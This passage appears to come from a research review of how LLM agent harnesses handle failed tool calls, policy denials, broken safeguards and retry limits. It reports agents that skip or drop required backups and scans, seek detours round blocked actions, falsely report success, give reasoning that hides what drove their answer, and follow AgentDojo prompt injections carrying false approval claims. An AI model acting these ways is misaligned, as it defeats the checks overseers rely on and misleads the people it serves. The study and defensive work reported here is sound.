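| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.47 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.92 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.71 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

Almost all the exact repeats come from the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen3-0.6B had the most negative gain per token but never reproduced the failed call, because some other string was still more probable. A negative gain therefore doesn't mean an agent will repeat itself.

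### Copying and meaning

Adding a failed call to the transcript does two things. It puts the text of the call in front of the model, and it reports that the call failed. Gumaan separates the two effects with a third version of the transcript, in which the tool gives a neutral reply that acknowledges the call without reporting success or failure. Let $P_{\text{neutral}}$ be the probability that the model writes the call again after that reply. The copying term is the effect of the call's text alone:

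$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = \ln P_{\text{neutral}} - \ln P_{\text{before}}$$

The meaning term is the further effect of replacing the neutral reply with the error:

$$\Delta_{\text{sem}} = \ln P_{\text{error}} - \ln P_{\text{neutral}}$$

The two terms add up to $-G$. In the office test, the copying term averaged 14.50 nats and the meaning term 2.84, so copying accounts for about 83% of the effect. The meaning term would have been strongly negative if the models had made good use of the error message. It was slightly positive, perhaps because the message names the tool and the argument again. In program repair the meaning term was slightly negative, so the meaning of the error made the faulty program a little less likely, but copying raised its likelihood far more.

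Gumaan links this effect to earlier work on induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. The experiment shows that the presence of the call makes a repeat more likely, but it did not examine the models' internals, so it does not identify which parts are responsible.

Copying should also favour the correct call, which usually shares most of its text with the failed one. The correct call did become more probable, by 4.30 nats on average, but the failed call gained about 13 nats more than that. To check whether any similar failure would have the same effect, Gumaan also recorded a different wrong call as the failure. On the two models in this control, the substitution removed 13.71 nats of the failed call's increase. The exact string probably matters more than this figure suggests, because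 the substitute was another broken version of the same correct call and so still left some text to copy.

On the same two models, neither a one-phrase error message nor a long one with a corrective hint measurably changed the probability of repeating the failed call. A second failure of the same call raised it by a further 3.33 nats, so a loop becomes harder to leave as it goes on. Error messages can still matter, because this measure covers only the failed string and not whether the agent finishes its task. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment on ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately faulty tools, in which adding a note about what had gone wrong and which tools could help raised success from 10.9% to 28.1%.

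Larger models may copy less. In SmolLM2, the only family tested at more than one size, the copying term falls from 21.69 nats in the smallest model to 11.67 in the largest, while the meaning term hardly changes. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero gain at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan rejects the estimate as a forecast, and the experiment provides no evidence about frontier models.

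### Four remedies

If copying causes the repeats, a harness should be able to reduce them by changing the record. Gumaan compared four remedies:

- **An instruction.** The system prompt tells the model not to repeat a call that has failed.
- **A neutral description.** The harness replaces the call and its error with a short note, which names the tool and the type of error but leaves out the call's text.
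- **Deletion.** The harness removes the failed call and its error, leaving the transcript as it was before the attempt.
- **A decoder ban.** The harness leaves the transcript alone but stops the model from completing any string that has already failed. It blocks only the last token, and only if everything before it matches, so the model can still write a corrected call that begins the same way.

In the probability test, the instruction had no measurable effect, while the description removed 76% of the increase. On the two models where Gumaan tried it, a bare note that attempt 1 had failed did slightly better than the full description. The benefit therefore comes from leaving out the failed call, not from the wording of the note.

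Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, choose its own actions on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps per task. The table shows the share of tasks the model solved and the share of its failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failed action.

| Harness | Tasks solved | Exact repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 31% |
| Instruction | 58% | 24% |
| Neutral description | 33% | 16% |
| Deletion | 33% | 80% |
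| Decoder ban | 42% | 8% |
| Description and ban | 33% | 7% |

Only the instruction increased the number of tasks solved, from 10 to 14, though its effect on repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. The ban clearly reduced repetition but didn't change the number of tasks solved. The description roughly halved repetition, though the difference was just short of statistical significance, and the agent solved two fewer tasks.

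The lack of progress was partly due to this small model's many other mistakes. In about 18% of its actions, it wrote ordinary prose where the harness needed a tool call, such as announcing that it had cancelled a meeting. Preventing a repeat gives such an agent another step, but it may waste that step on a different mistake.

The ban can also turn exact repeats into reworded ones. In one case the agent converted 88 kilometres to miles and tried to save the result, but the tool rejected the call because it contained a Python function. With the standard harness, the agent sent the same call five times. With the ban, it kept the faulty part and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Gumaan's second count of repeats ignores argument order but counts a call with an extra argument as new, so the 8% figure leaves out some reworded repeats.

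Deleting the evidence of each failed call did worst because of greedy decoding. A model that always picks the most probable token writes the same call when given the same transcript. The call fails again, the harness deletes the evidence again, and this repeats until the agent runs out of steps. With random sampling, the next attempt could differ.

This result also complicates the claim that feedback backfires. Deletion restores the context from before the failure, so comparing it with the standard harness shows how recording a failure affects the model's own mistakes. Recording the failure cut exact repeats from 80% to 31%. The probability test gave the opposite result because it used planted mistakes that the models would never have written under greedy decoding, so copying had plenty of room to raise their probability. The model's own failed call was already its first choice, so any change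 to the context could lead it to write something else.

The figures come from running one small model once on each task, and each task accounts for about four percentage points. They show that deletion under greedy decoding is a poor remedy, but they can't establish which of the other remedies would work best in a larger agent.

### Clearing the context before a retry

In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) recommends the opposite, clearing the context before each new attempt. An attempt here is a whole run at a task, which may involve many tool calls. In the paper's model, Yang assumes that a failed run contaminates the context and makes the next one less likely to succeed.

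Let $p_0$ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, and $p_1$ the lower chance for each later attempt, made with a failure still in the context. The chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$P_K = p_0 + (1-p_0)\left[1-(1-p_1)^{K-1}\right],$$

which simplifies to $1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$. The last expression subtracts the chance that every attempt fails.

Yang fits this formula to published results for Verdent, a coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The agent solved 76.1% of the tasks on its first attempt (pass@1) and 81.2% within three attempts (pass@3). If every attempt at every task had an independent 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would solve 98.6%. The formula matches both results if a failure in the context cuts the chance of success from 76.1% ($p_0$) to 11.3% ($p_1$).

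A formula with two adjustable numbers can nearly always match two results, so the close fit is very weak evidence. The same results also have an explanation without contamination, which is that some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the agent always solves 73% of the tasks and has an 11.3% chance on each of the remaining 27%, however many times it has failed before. It then solves

$$0.73 + 0.27 \times 0.113 \approx 0.761$$

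of the tasks on the first attempt and

$$0.73 + 0.27 \times (1-0.887^3) \approx 0.812$$

within three.

More attempts would not distinguish the two explanations either. If the agent always solves a share $s$ of the tasks and solves each of the others with probability $q$ on each attempt, its success within $K$ attempts is $1-(1-s)(1-q)^K$. Setting $q = p_1$ and choosing $s$ so that $(1-s)(1-q) = 1-p_0$ gives exactly Yang's formula for every $K$. Distinguishing the explanations would require retrying the same failed tasks with and without the earlier attempts in the context.

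Differences in difficulty between tasks could plausibly explain the gap that Yang attributes to contamination in Verdent. Yang also reports results for two other coding agents, USEagent and OpenHands, which made five fresh attempts at each task, so earlier failures could not contaminate later attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, USEagent would have solved 86.7% of the tasks and OpenHands 79.0%, but they solved 49.5% and 44.1%. Yang attributes these gaps, which are about twice as large as Verdent's, to differences in difficulty.

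The two explanations predict different effects of clearing the context. With Yang's values, clearing it would raise success within three attempts from 81.2% to 98.6%, but if differences in difficulty explain the results, it would have no effect. Yang's proof that clearing always helps assumes that $p_1$ is lower than $p_0$ and that a cleared attempt has the same chance of success as the first, which are the points in dispute.

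Gumaan's deletion experiment shows that clearing the context fails completely when nothing else makes the next attempt different. It does not directly refute the advice to clear the context, because it removed single failed steps rather than whole attempts. It also used greedy decoding, while in Yang's model each cleared attempt is an independent draw.

### Editing the record in larger models

Woo and colleagues tested changes to the transcript in 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one version, the harness replaced the failed call and its error with a note that described the failure and recommended a next step. In another, it kept the exchange and added the same note in a new user message. Removing the exchange led to what they call a "severe stopping failure" in Llama models, and keeping it avoided the problem. Across all models, the second version did about as well as the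 first or better, though it wasn't the best choice for every model.

On ToolMaze, adding the note while keeping the exchange raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points in models with 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points in those with 32–70 billion. On a second benchmark, which also includes silent data corruption, adding the note produced no measurable gain. The note includes advice on whether to retry, change the call or stop, so the gains on ToolMaze reflect that advice as well as its position. The note also repeats the failed call's arguments, so the experiment doesn't test Gumaan's idea of leaving them out.

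Cleaning the transcript carries a further risk when actions have lasting effects. A harness can remove a mistaken database entry from the transcript, but the entry stays in the database. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using two stronger commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They acknowledge the case for cleaning, citing earlier work in which models, including larger ones, did worse once their context contained their own mistakes.

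Their first experiment used tasks in which an agent looks up information and fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. They paused 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value. They then edited the transcript, leaving the wrong value in the grid in every version, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They measured how many of the next two or three outstanding squares, usually including the wrong one, held the correct value at the end.

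With the original transcript, the models got 50% of these squares right. When Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote it as though the agent had entered the correct value, the models scored 44%. When they kept the mistake and added a note that identified it and gave the correct value, the models scored 66%. With a neutral note of the same length, the models scored 51%, so adding a message made little difference by itself.

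Simple copying doesn't explain this result, because the rewritten transcript showed the correct value in the agent's own call, and a model that copied from it should have done better than one that saw the wrong value. The models may instead have treated the transcript as a list of finished work and not gone back to the square. But that doesn't explain the loss on other squares, which made up about two-thirds of the total and for which Pakhomov and colleagues have no mechanism.

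The gain from the truthful note is larger than one could expect from a working harness, because the note contained the correct answer. About three-quarters of the gain came from the square given in the note. The runs were also limited to 24 steps, and 71% of them reached that limit, so some models might have corrected more squares with more steps.

The harmful edit in the grid experiment presented a failure as a success. A harness that condenses a long transcript could make the same mistake if it kept a step's intended result but dropped the evidence that it failed. The grid results do not count against Gumaan's neutral description, which leaves out the text of the failed call but still reports the failure.

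The second experiment tested false reports of both success and failure. Pakhomov and colleagues used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications with a shared database, and froze 65 tasks just after an agent had changed some data. They then either kept the change or undid it. In either case, they showed the next model a message saying that the action had succeeded or one saying that it had failed. The table gives the share of whole tasks that the two models then completed.

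| State of the database | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change absent | 28% | 45% |
| Change present | 49% | 38% |

The models did better when the message matched the database. A false report of failure can also cause a harmful retry, like a duplicate payment after a timeout. In the 40 tasks where the original action had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The wording may explain part of the difference, because the failure message stated that no data had changed, while the success messages were ordinary confirmations from each application.

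## Repeating an action that a rule has refused

An agent can conclude from a denial that the action never ran, which it often can't conclude from an error. If the policy check is an ordinary program applying fixed rules, it will keep denying the same call until something the rules depend on changes.

The right response to a refusal depends on the rule. Suppose an agent for an online shop tries to refund an order and a rule blocks it. If the rule requires the customer's confirmation, the agent should ask for it and repeat the same call once the customer confirms. If the shop refunds only to the original payment method, the agent should change the request to use that method. If the refund needs approval that the customer can't give, the agent should ask someone who can. If the deadline for returns has passed, the agent should stop and tell the customer why it hasn't made the refund. Some agents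 instead look for another way to get the blocked result, which defeats the purpose of the rule.

Changing the request is reasonable only if the user would accept the change. Sankar and colleagues give the example of an account that has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget. A policy check would deny a further payment of 70 but allow one of 40. Paying 40 makes sense if the task allows a smaller amount, but not if the user ordered something that costs 70.

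### Bare and explained denials

An agent can choose among these responses only if it knows which rule it broke. Sankar and colleagues tested how much it helps to name that rule in the denial. They used 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which the agent works under a written company policy. The five Qwen models attempted each task once with no policy check, once with bare denials and once with explained ones. A bare denial indicated only that the call had not run, while an explained one also included the broken rule and a hint.

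| Measure | No check | Bare denial | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | – | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later recovered | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

An action counts as recovered if the agent met the missing requirement and the action then went through. The rise in recoveries was statistically significant, but the rise in completed tasks from 68.9% to 70.9% was not. Bare denials significantly reduced the number of completed tasks compared with having no check, but explained denials did not.

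Agents repeated a denied call less often when the denial came with an explanation. Their next attempt at the action was the same call, denied again, in 22% of cases, compared with 30% after a bare denial. But less repetition accounts for less than half of the drop in blocked calls, and the rest came from fewer actions being denied. Agents made about 1.6 blocked calls per denied action with bare denials and 1.4 with explanations. At the bare-denial rate, the 526 actions denied with explanations would have produced about 834 blocked calls, 149 fewer than the total with bare denials. Less repetition accounts for a further drop of 115. Fewer actions may have been denied because agents learned from one explained denial not to break the same rule elsewhere, or simply because the two sets of conversations went differently.

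Recoveries also explain only part of the rise in completed tasks. With explanations, the models completed about 28 more tasks out of 1,390, but the number of completed tasks that included a recovered action rose by ten, from 25 to 35. Some of the remaining increase may come from agents wasting fewer steps, and some is probably chance, because each model attempted each task only once and the simulated customer could answer differently each time.

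The largest model's results show how much chance can matter. Qwen3.8-27B recovered ten denied actions with explanations and three without, but its share of completed tasks fell from 75.9% to 71.2% with explanations. It completed 43 tasks only with bare denials. In 35 of those, the agent in the explained version never received a denial, so the explanations can't have caused those failures. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, recovered five actions in each version and repeated denied calls equally often in both. It may not have been capable enough to use the explanations.

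### How many denied actions an agent should recover

More than 90% of the denied actions were never recovered, even when the agents received explanations. Many of those actions should never have been allowed, so the result is less poor than it sounds.

Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 denials. In only 483 of them (30%) could the original call succeed after an earlier step or the customer's approval. The rest needed a different call or none. If the same share holds for the 526 actions denied with an explanation, about 160 of those were recoverable by the original call, and the agents recovered 48, or roughly 30% of the 160. The same calculation gives 18% for denials without an explanation.

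These estimates are rough. The 30% share counts every denial, so an action denied five times counts five times, and it combines the bare and explained versions. The customer may also refuse to approve an action, and the agent is then right not to carry it out. Still, the estimates suggest that agents missed most of their chances to recover, though by a smaller margin than the headline figure implies.

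The recovery rate also counts stopping correctly as a failure to recover. An agent that tells a customer the return deadline has passed has handled the denial well, but it counts the same as an agent that never asked the customer for a confirmation they would have given. A better measure would compare the agent's response to each denial with the response the situation required.

Stopping can raise the number of completed tasks. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built a system that turns a written policy into rules for a policy check. They tested it on the airline and retail tasks in τ²-bench with Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google. In the airline tasks, the check cut the number of changes the agent made from 1.41 to 0.46 per conversation. The share of tasks completed on a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which was not significant. The chance of completing a task on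 all three attempts rose significantly, from 23% to 37%. The benchmark counts a task as failed if the agent leaves the wrong data behind, so blocking a forbidden cancellation can turn a failure into a success. In retail, the agent made almost as many changes as before, and the share of completed tasks did not change significantly.

Some refused calls may be fixable without the model's judgement. For denials caused by wrong values, Sankar and colleagues had a program search for a small change to the call that the rules would allow, such as refunding to the original payment method. It found one for 88 of the 252 denials, typically in two milliseconds. The search ran after the experiment, so the agents never received these suggestions. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent had made the suggested call on its own after the denial. It completed the task in 16 of those cases, compared with 7 of the other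 66. The difference doesn't prove that the suggestions would help, since an agent that finds the right fix is probably already doing better on the task.

### Approvals that cover one attempt

A rule can also refuse a call that it allowed a moment earlier. In the system built by Yu and colleagues, each attempt to change data uses up the customer's confirmation, even if the attempt fails.

Suppose a customer agrees to a flight change, and the agent calls the booking tool with the date in the wrong format. The tool returns an error. The agent corrects the date and tries again, which is the proper response to an error. The policy check denies the second call because the first one used up the customer's confirmation.

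The agent may find this denial hard to interpret. Denials in this system name the rule and quote the policy sentence behind it. Here, that sentence requires the customer's confirmation, but the customer has already said yes in the transcript. The agent needs to ask again because an earlier attempt used up that confirmation, and a message giving this reason would be much clearer than a quotation from the policy.

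Yu and colleagues defend the rule on security grounds. An agent that keeps retrying on its own may gradually move away from the call the customer approved, so they treat each retry as a new action that needs new consent. The argument is strong when the retry changes the flight or the price, but weaker when it changes only the date format, because the customer then has to answer the same question twice.

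A narrower rule could keep the confirmation valid if the corrected call has the same effect and the first attempt certainly changed nothing. The second condition is harder to establish. The check built by Sankar and colleagues records each permitted call before the tool runs. If the outcome is unknown and the operation is allowed only once, the check keeps it locked, so an agent can't pay twice because the message confirming the first payment was lost. Each of their confirmations applies to only one exact action and expires after one use.

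Whether one confirmation covers several changes can depend on how the policy is interpreted. Yu and colleagues applied their rules to recorded conversations in which the agent had completed the task without a check, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review the 109 calls that the rules would have refused. Claude judged 57 of them permissible. In 48 of those cases, it disagreed with the rules about confirmation. It accepted one "yes" for several changes that the agent had announced together, while the rules required a separate "yes" for each change. Claude also made clear factual mistakes in a related review, so its verdicts don't settle which reading is right.

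### Conditions that the agent cannot meet

Sometimes the rules also block the action that a denial message calls for. The retail policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to verify the customer's identity at the start of the conversation. When Yu and colleagues had a language model turn this requirement into a rule, the draft blocked every tool until the agent had verified the customer, including the two lookups, by email and by name and postcode, that perform the verification. An agent following the explanation would try to look up the customer and receive the same denial, so no conversation could succeed.

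Their system catches this fault before anyone uses the rule. It keeps a table of the tools that can satisfy each condition. If a rule blocks a set of tools $T$ until some condition holds, and the tools in set $E$ can satisfy that condition, the system changes the blocked set to

$$T \setminus E,$$

meaning everything in $T$ except the tools in $E$. The lookups become available, and the other tools stay locked until the agent has used one of them. If the agent has no tool that can satisfy the condition, the system rejects the rule. This happened with a draft that required identity verification in the airline tasks, which have no tool for it. The draft would have blocked all 14 airline tools permanently.

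Such faults were common in the drafts. In a test with all the rule checks turned off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. The checks examine one rule at a time, so they miss cases where two rules each block the tool that would satisfy the other.

A rule can also run without errors but enforce the opposite of the policy. The telecoms policy requires an agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. One draft rule blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by applying the rule to recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs.

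An agent can't repair a faulty rule by retrying, and it shouldn't decide that the rule doesn't apply. It should report the problem to someone who can change the rule. A good explanation helps here too, because a person who sees the refused call next to the policy sentence can quickly spot the contradiction. A harness could also look for a check that denies the step its own hint recommends, which is a clear sign of this fault.

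### When the safeguard breaks down

An agent should sometimes treat an error as a denial. Suppose company rules require a virus scan before any upload, and the scan returns an error because the scanner is unavailable. If the rule exists only in the agent's instructions, nothing prevents the upload. The agent can retry the scan or use another approved scanner, but the rule still forbids the upload until a scan succeeds.

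In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do in this position. They gave seven models 12 tasks that involved editing files, uploading them or querying a database. Each task required a safeguard first, such as a backup, a content scan or an access check. In some runs the researchers made the safeguard fail temporarily, without changing the agent's instructions or telling it to skip anything.

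In 41 of 249 runs with these targeted failures (16.5%), the agent dropped the safeguard after the failure and continued. It did the same in 9 of 247 runs with random failures, partly because those failures hit the safeguard less often. The agent still completed the task in 39 of the 50 runs where it dropped the safeguard, so a test that measured only task completion would have counted those 39 as successes.

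Even when every service was working, agents skipped the safeguard in 33.5% of runs. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a safeguard after a targeted failure, but in 25 of 36 runs it worked without protection from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept the safeguard in all 36 of its runs. Several of the models date from 2024 or 2025, so these rates may not apply to the strongest current agents.

Clearer error messages made little difference. In a second experiment with four models, Ma and colleagues varied whether the safeguard returned a status of failed, incomplete or unknown. Agents dropped the safeguard in 30%, 31% and 34% of runs respectively. In 68 runs, agents planned to continue without protection even after a verification tool had correctly reported that it was missing.

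Repeated failures made DeepSeek V4 Pro much more likely to drop the safeguard. It did so in 7 of 36 runs when one failure was possible, 16 when two were possible and 20 when three were possible. Qwen Plus showed no such pattern, with 13, 10 and 11.

The solution is to refuse the action until the required safeguard is in place. Ma and colleagues added a check that did this for uploads, edits and queries, whichever tool the agent used. Agents worked unprotected in 97 runs without the check and in none of 576 scheduled runs with it, as expected if the check works.

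The study also compared a general refusal with one that included guidance on how to proceed safely. The agents had the same tools in both versions, and the first three calls to the safeguard failed. GPT-4o mini safely completed 21 of 33 tasks with guidance and 9 of 35 without it. DeepSeek Flash safely completed all 35 with guidance and 28 of 36 without it. The improvement was clear for DeepSeek Flash but less certain for GPT-4o mini. Qwen Plus improved less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly all the tasks even without guidance.

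These gains are much larger than the two-point rise that Sankar and colleagues measured, perhaps because the tasks differed. In the safeguard experiment, the agent always had a safe way to finish, so better guidance could always help. In the customer-service tasks, an explanation could help the agent meet a condition for an action, but many denied actions should not have gone through at all.

### Whether to explain the rule

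These results support explaining denials, but some details may be worth withholding because they could reveal how to technically satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose. For example, if a bank's agent learns the exact amount above which a transfer needs review, it may tell a customer who wants to avoid the review.

Agents have often been given the rule already. In τ²-bench, for example, the agent receives the written policy at the start, so explaining a denial mostly points it to the relevant part. Withholding the explanation would hide very little and make it harder for the agent to recover honestly.

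When a rule is secret, the risk that an agent will fool the check depends on where the check gets its facts. A check that reads a confirmation from a separate screen and an order's status from the database is hard to fool, because even an agent that knows the rule still has to obtain the confirmation. The check is much weaker if it relies on the agent's description of its own action, because the agent can learn from each refusal how to make that description more acceptable.

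Yu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the rules, using banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that places an attacker's instructions in the documents an agent reads. In this version, the instructions also falsely stated that the rules' conditions had been met, for example that the account holder had approved a payment. Without a policy check, the attack succeeded in 50 of 144 runs. With the check, it never succeeded, although the agent tried to carry out the attacker's request in 61 runs. The false claims didn't affect the check because it used only facts from the user's own messages and tool results.

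An attacker who knew the rules could still exploit their gaps. In 7 of the 144 runs, an attack misled the agent into making a payment that the rules allowed because the recipient already appeared in the account's history. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves, so the result is weaker evidence than a test by independent attackers would be.

The customer-service experiment offers a little evidence on whether explanations teach agents to exploit gaps in the rules. Sankar and colleagues had a model look for completed actions that broke the full written policy, including parts that their rules did not cover. It found such actions in 5.6% of conversations when denials came without explanations and 6.5% when they came with them. The difference was not significant, and both figures were below the 9.7% without a check. The model often overlooked relevant facts, so a small effect could have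 gone unnoticed.

A sensible default is for the harness to tell the agent what condition must be met and who can meet it. If the exact limit is sensitive, the harness can leave it out of the message and log it for the staff who handle the case.

### When to stop trying

An agent that doesn't know whether a block is permanent needs a limit on its attempts. Let $q$ be the probability that the block is permanent, and let $r$ be the chance that one attempt clears a temporary block. If the attempts are independent, the probability that the block is permanent after $n$ failed attempts is

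$$P_n = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-r)^n}.$$

The second term in the denominator is the probability that the block is temporary and all $n$ attempts have failed. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is $(1-P_n)r$. Suppose half of all blocks are permanent and an attempt clears a temporary one 70% of the time.

| Failed attempts | Block is permanent | Next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35% |
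| 1 | 77% | 16% |
| 2 | 92% | 6% |
| 3 | 97% | 2% |

If clearing the block is worth $V$ and each attempt costs $c$, the agent should stop when

$$(1-P_n)\,r\,V < c.$$

If an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 10%, for example, the agent should try twice and then stop, because the third attempt has only a 6% chance. Each failure lowers the chance further, so later attempts won't be worthwhile either.

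The best limit depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If an attempt clears a temporary block only 30% of the time, three failures raise the probability that the block is permanent to just 74%, and ten failures raise it to 97%. Attempts made within seconds of each other may also fail for the same reason, in which case three failures provide little more information than one. An agent waiting for a scanner to restart should therefore space out its attempts.

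For an exact repeat of a denied call, $r$ is zero if the check applies fixed rules and nothing else has changed. The repeat can't succeed, and its failure doesn't show whether the block is permanent, so the limit for such repeats should be zero. An attempt should count only if the agent has done something that might change the answer, such as asking for approval, or has waited for a broken service to recover.

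The customer-service experiment provides a rough comparison with the assumed 35%. When denials came without explanations, the agent met the requirement and repeated the call successfully after 4% of them, and repeated the call only to be denied again after 30%. A repeated call therefore succeeded about one time in eight. With explanations, the figures were 7% and 22%, or about one time in four. Both success rates are below 35%, so these agents had less reason to retry than the agent in the table.

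A clear explanation often makes the calculation unnecessary. If the reason given is that the return deadline has passed, $q$ is close to one, and the agent should stop at once. If the reason is that the customer hasn't confirmed, the agent should ask the customer and stop if the answer is no.

Existing retry limits roughly match the calculation. *OSGUARD* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested an agent that operates a desktop computer while a second model reviews each action before it runs. If the reviewer blocks an action, it gives a reason, and the agent can propose two revised actions from the same state. If the reviewer blocks those too, the run ends and counts as a failure. With the numbers in the table, the chance that a block is permanent after two failed retries is 92%.

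The limit ended 2 of the 45 runs in the experiment. Without the reviewer, the agent had completed one of those tasks unsafely and the other safely, so the limit prevented one harmful result and one good one. Two cases are far too few to judge the limit, but they show why ending the run is a poor last step when the reviewer can be wrong. The best reviewer correctly classified 80% of a separate set of individual actions.

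Another reason to keep the retry limit low is that the reviewer can make mistakes. If it wrongly approves an unsafe action 10% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that makes three unsafe proposals has about a 27% chance of getting at least one approved. The drawback of a low limit is that an agent with a legitimate request has fewer chances to correct it.

In *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), developers choose how many times an agent can retry. When the agent reaches the limit, the harness blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all earlier feedback. That person can supply the missing approval, correct a faulty rule or confirm that the agent was right to stop. The paper's checks fixed 19.9% of agents' failures and wrongly intervened in only 0.5% of cases. But the checks looked mainly for missing values and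 for skipped or unnecessary steps, so these figures don't show how well agents recover from a refusal under company policy.

It also matters which attempts count towards the limit. In the desktop experiment, the limit applied to each state separately, so the agent got a fresh set of attempts after any approved action. A limit on identical calls has a similar weakness, because a reworded call counts as new. A better limit would count failed attempts to meet the same condition for the same order, file or account. A denial that names the broken rule gives the harness most of the information it needs to do this.

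## Explanations that nothing supports

Before an agent retries, changes its approach or gives up, it usually writes an explanation of what happened. That explanation can be wrong even when the transcript contains all the information needed for a correct one. This is often called "hallucinated reasoning", but the term covers four separate faults, and a test that detects one can miss the others.

### Four faults and a test for each

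An agent may have a false belief about the state of the world. Comparing what it writes with the latest observation, or with the application itself, can reveal this. In one transcript from Zhang and colleagues, an agent had to message several employees about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open the chat with Mark Johnson, but its click was malformed and the screen still showed Mike's chat. The agent assumed it had switched chats and sent Mark's password to Mike.

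An agent may also blame a failure on something that didn't cause it. One can test the explanation by changing only what the agent blames and seeing whether the result changes, or by keeping that the same and seeing whether the agent still fails. In the *Reflexion* transcript about the mug and the desk lamp, the agent blamed the order in which it had looked for them. It kept the same order on the next attempt and succeeded, so the order wasn't the cause.

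An agent may give a reason that played no part in its action. Reading the transcript won't reveal this, because the reason can be sensible and even true. Researchers can test for it by changing another possible influence, keeping the rest of the prompt the same and checking whether the action changes. In an example in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered D to a multiple-choice question. When the researchers added metadata to the prompt that gave C as the answer, the model switched to C without mentioning the metadata in its written reasoning.

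The fourth fault is false success, which a check of the final state can detect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, when the database has no record of it. The check shows that the report is false, but not whether the agent misread the state or ended with a routine closing message.

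### How a wrong diagnosis lasts

In the mug transcript, one fault leads to another. The game listed a clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils on desk 2, but the agent wrote that it had found a lamp there.

When the agent tried to use the lamp, the game reported only that nothing happened. The agent's reflection blamed the search order, though no observation supported this. Shinn and colleagues nevertheless accept that diagnosis and describe the failure as inefficient planning. The harness stored the reflection, and the agent read it on the second attempt as an established lesson.

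Here the wrong diagnosis did no damage, because the agent ignored it. A wrong diagnosis is more dangerous when it stops the agent from finding out that it is wrong. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that concludes that a certain parameter always makes an API call fail. The agent avoids the call from then on, so it never collects the evidence against its conclusion. Suppose it still tries the call in a share $e$ of its runs, and the call works in a share $p$ of those. On average, it takes

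$$\frac{1}{ep}$$

runs to produce the first success that contradicts the lesson. If $e$ is 2% and $p$ is 90%, that is about 56 runs.

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for false lessons in existing logs of a Reflexion agent that used GPT-3.5 on 134 household tasks. In 50 of the tasks the agent wrote at least one reflection. For each of these, they calculated a repetition rate,

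$$RRR = \frac{\text{reflections that nearly copy an earlier one}}{\text{all reflections after the first}}.$$

The rate was at least 0.5 in 16 tasks, and none of the 121 reflections in those tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one of these tasks, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections discussed a tomato and a microwave, although the game restated the correct task before every attempt. A reflection that leaves out the object can still be true, for example if it names the right desk, but the tomato reflections were plainly false.

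It is less clear that these memories did harm. Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and erased the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt that had reportedly taken seven and eight attempts in the original logs, and Dixit and colleagues concluded that the stored reflections had misled it. But a Reflexion agent has no reflections on its first attempt either, so erasing them can't explain first-attempt successes.

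The agent failed the other 14 tasks within ten attempts. The paper is inconsistent about how the original runs of the 16 tasks ended. It reports that they took 7.6 trials on average to solve, but a table counts none of them as solved. Their trial counts add up to 121, the same as the number of reflections. We would expect this match if each run ended when the agent succeeded. If so, the agent solved ten tasks within ten attempts while using these memories, but could not solve them without the memories.

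### A lesson from bad luck

Nakayashiki (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Lessons from Luck*, fixing the evidence in advance and changing only the stored lesson. Each of 256 invented scenarios described a recurring task, such as sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. In a log of past runs, the better tool had worked 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. In the main condition, an agent had used the better tool and the run had failed for no lasting reason.

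A model read this run and wrote a lesson from it. A new session of the same model then received the full log, the result of the last run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. It should nearly always have kept the better tool, because if a tool has worked in 162 of 180 runs, one more failure lowers its success rate only from 90% to 89.5%.

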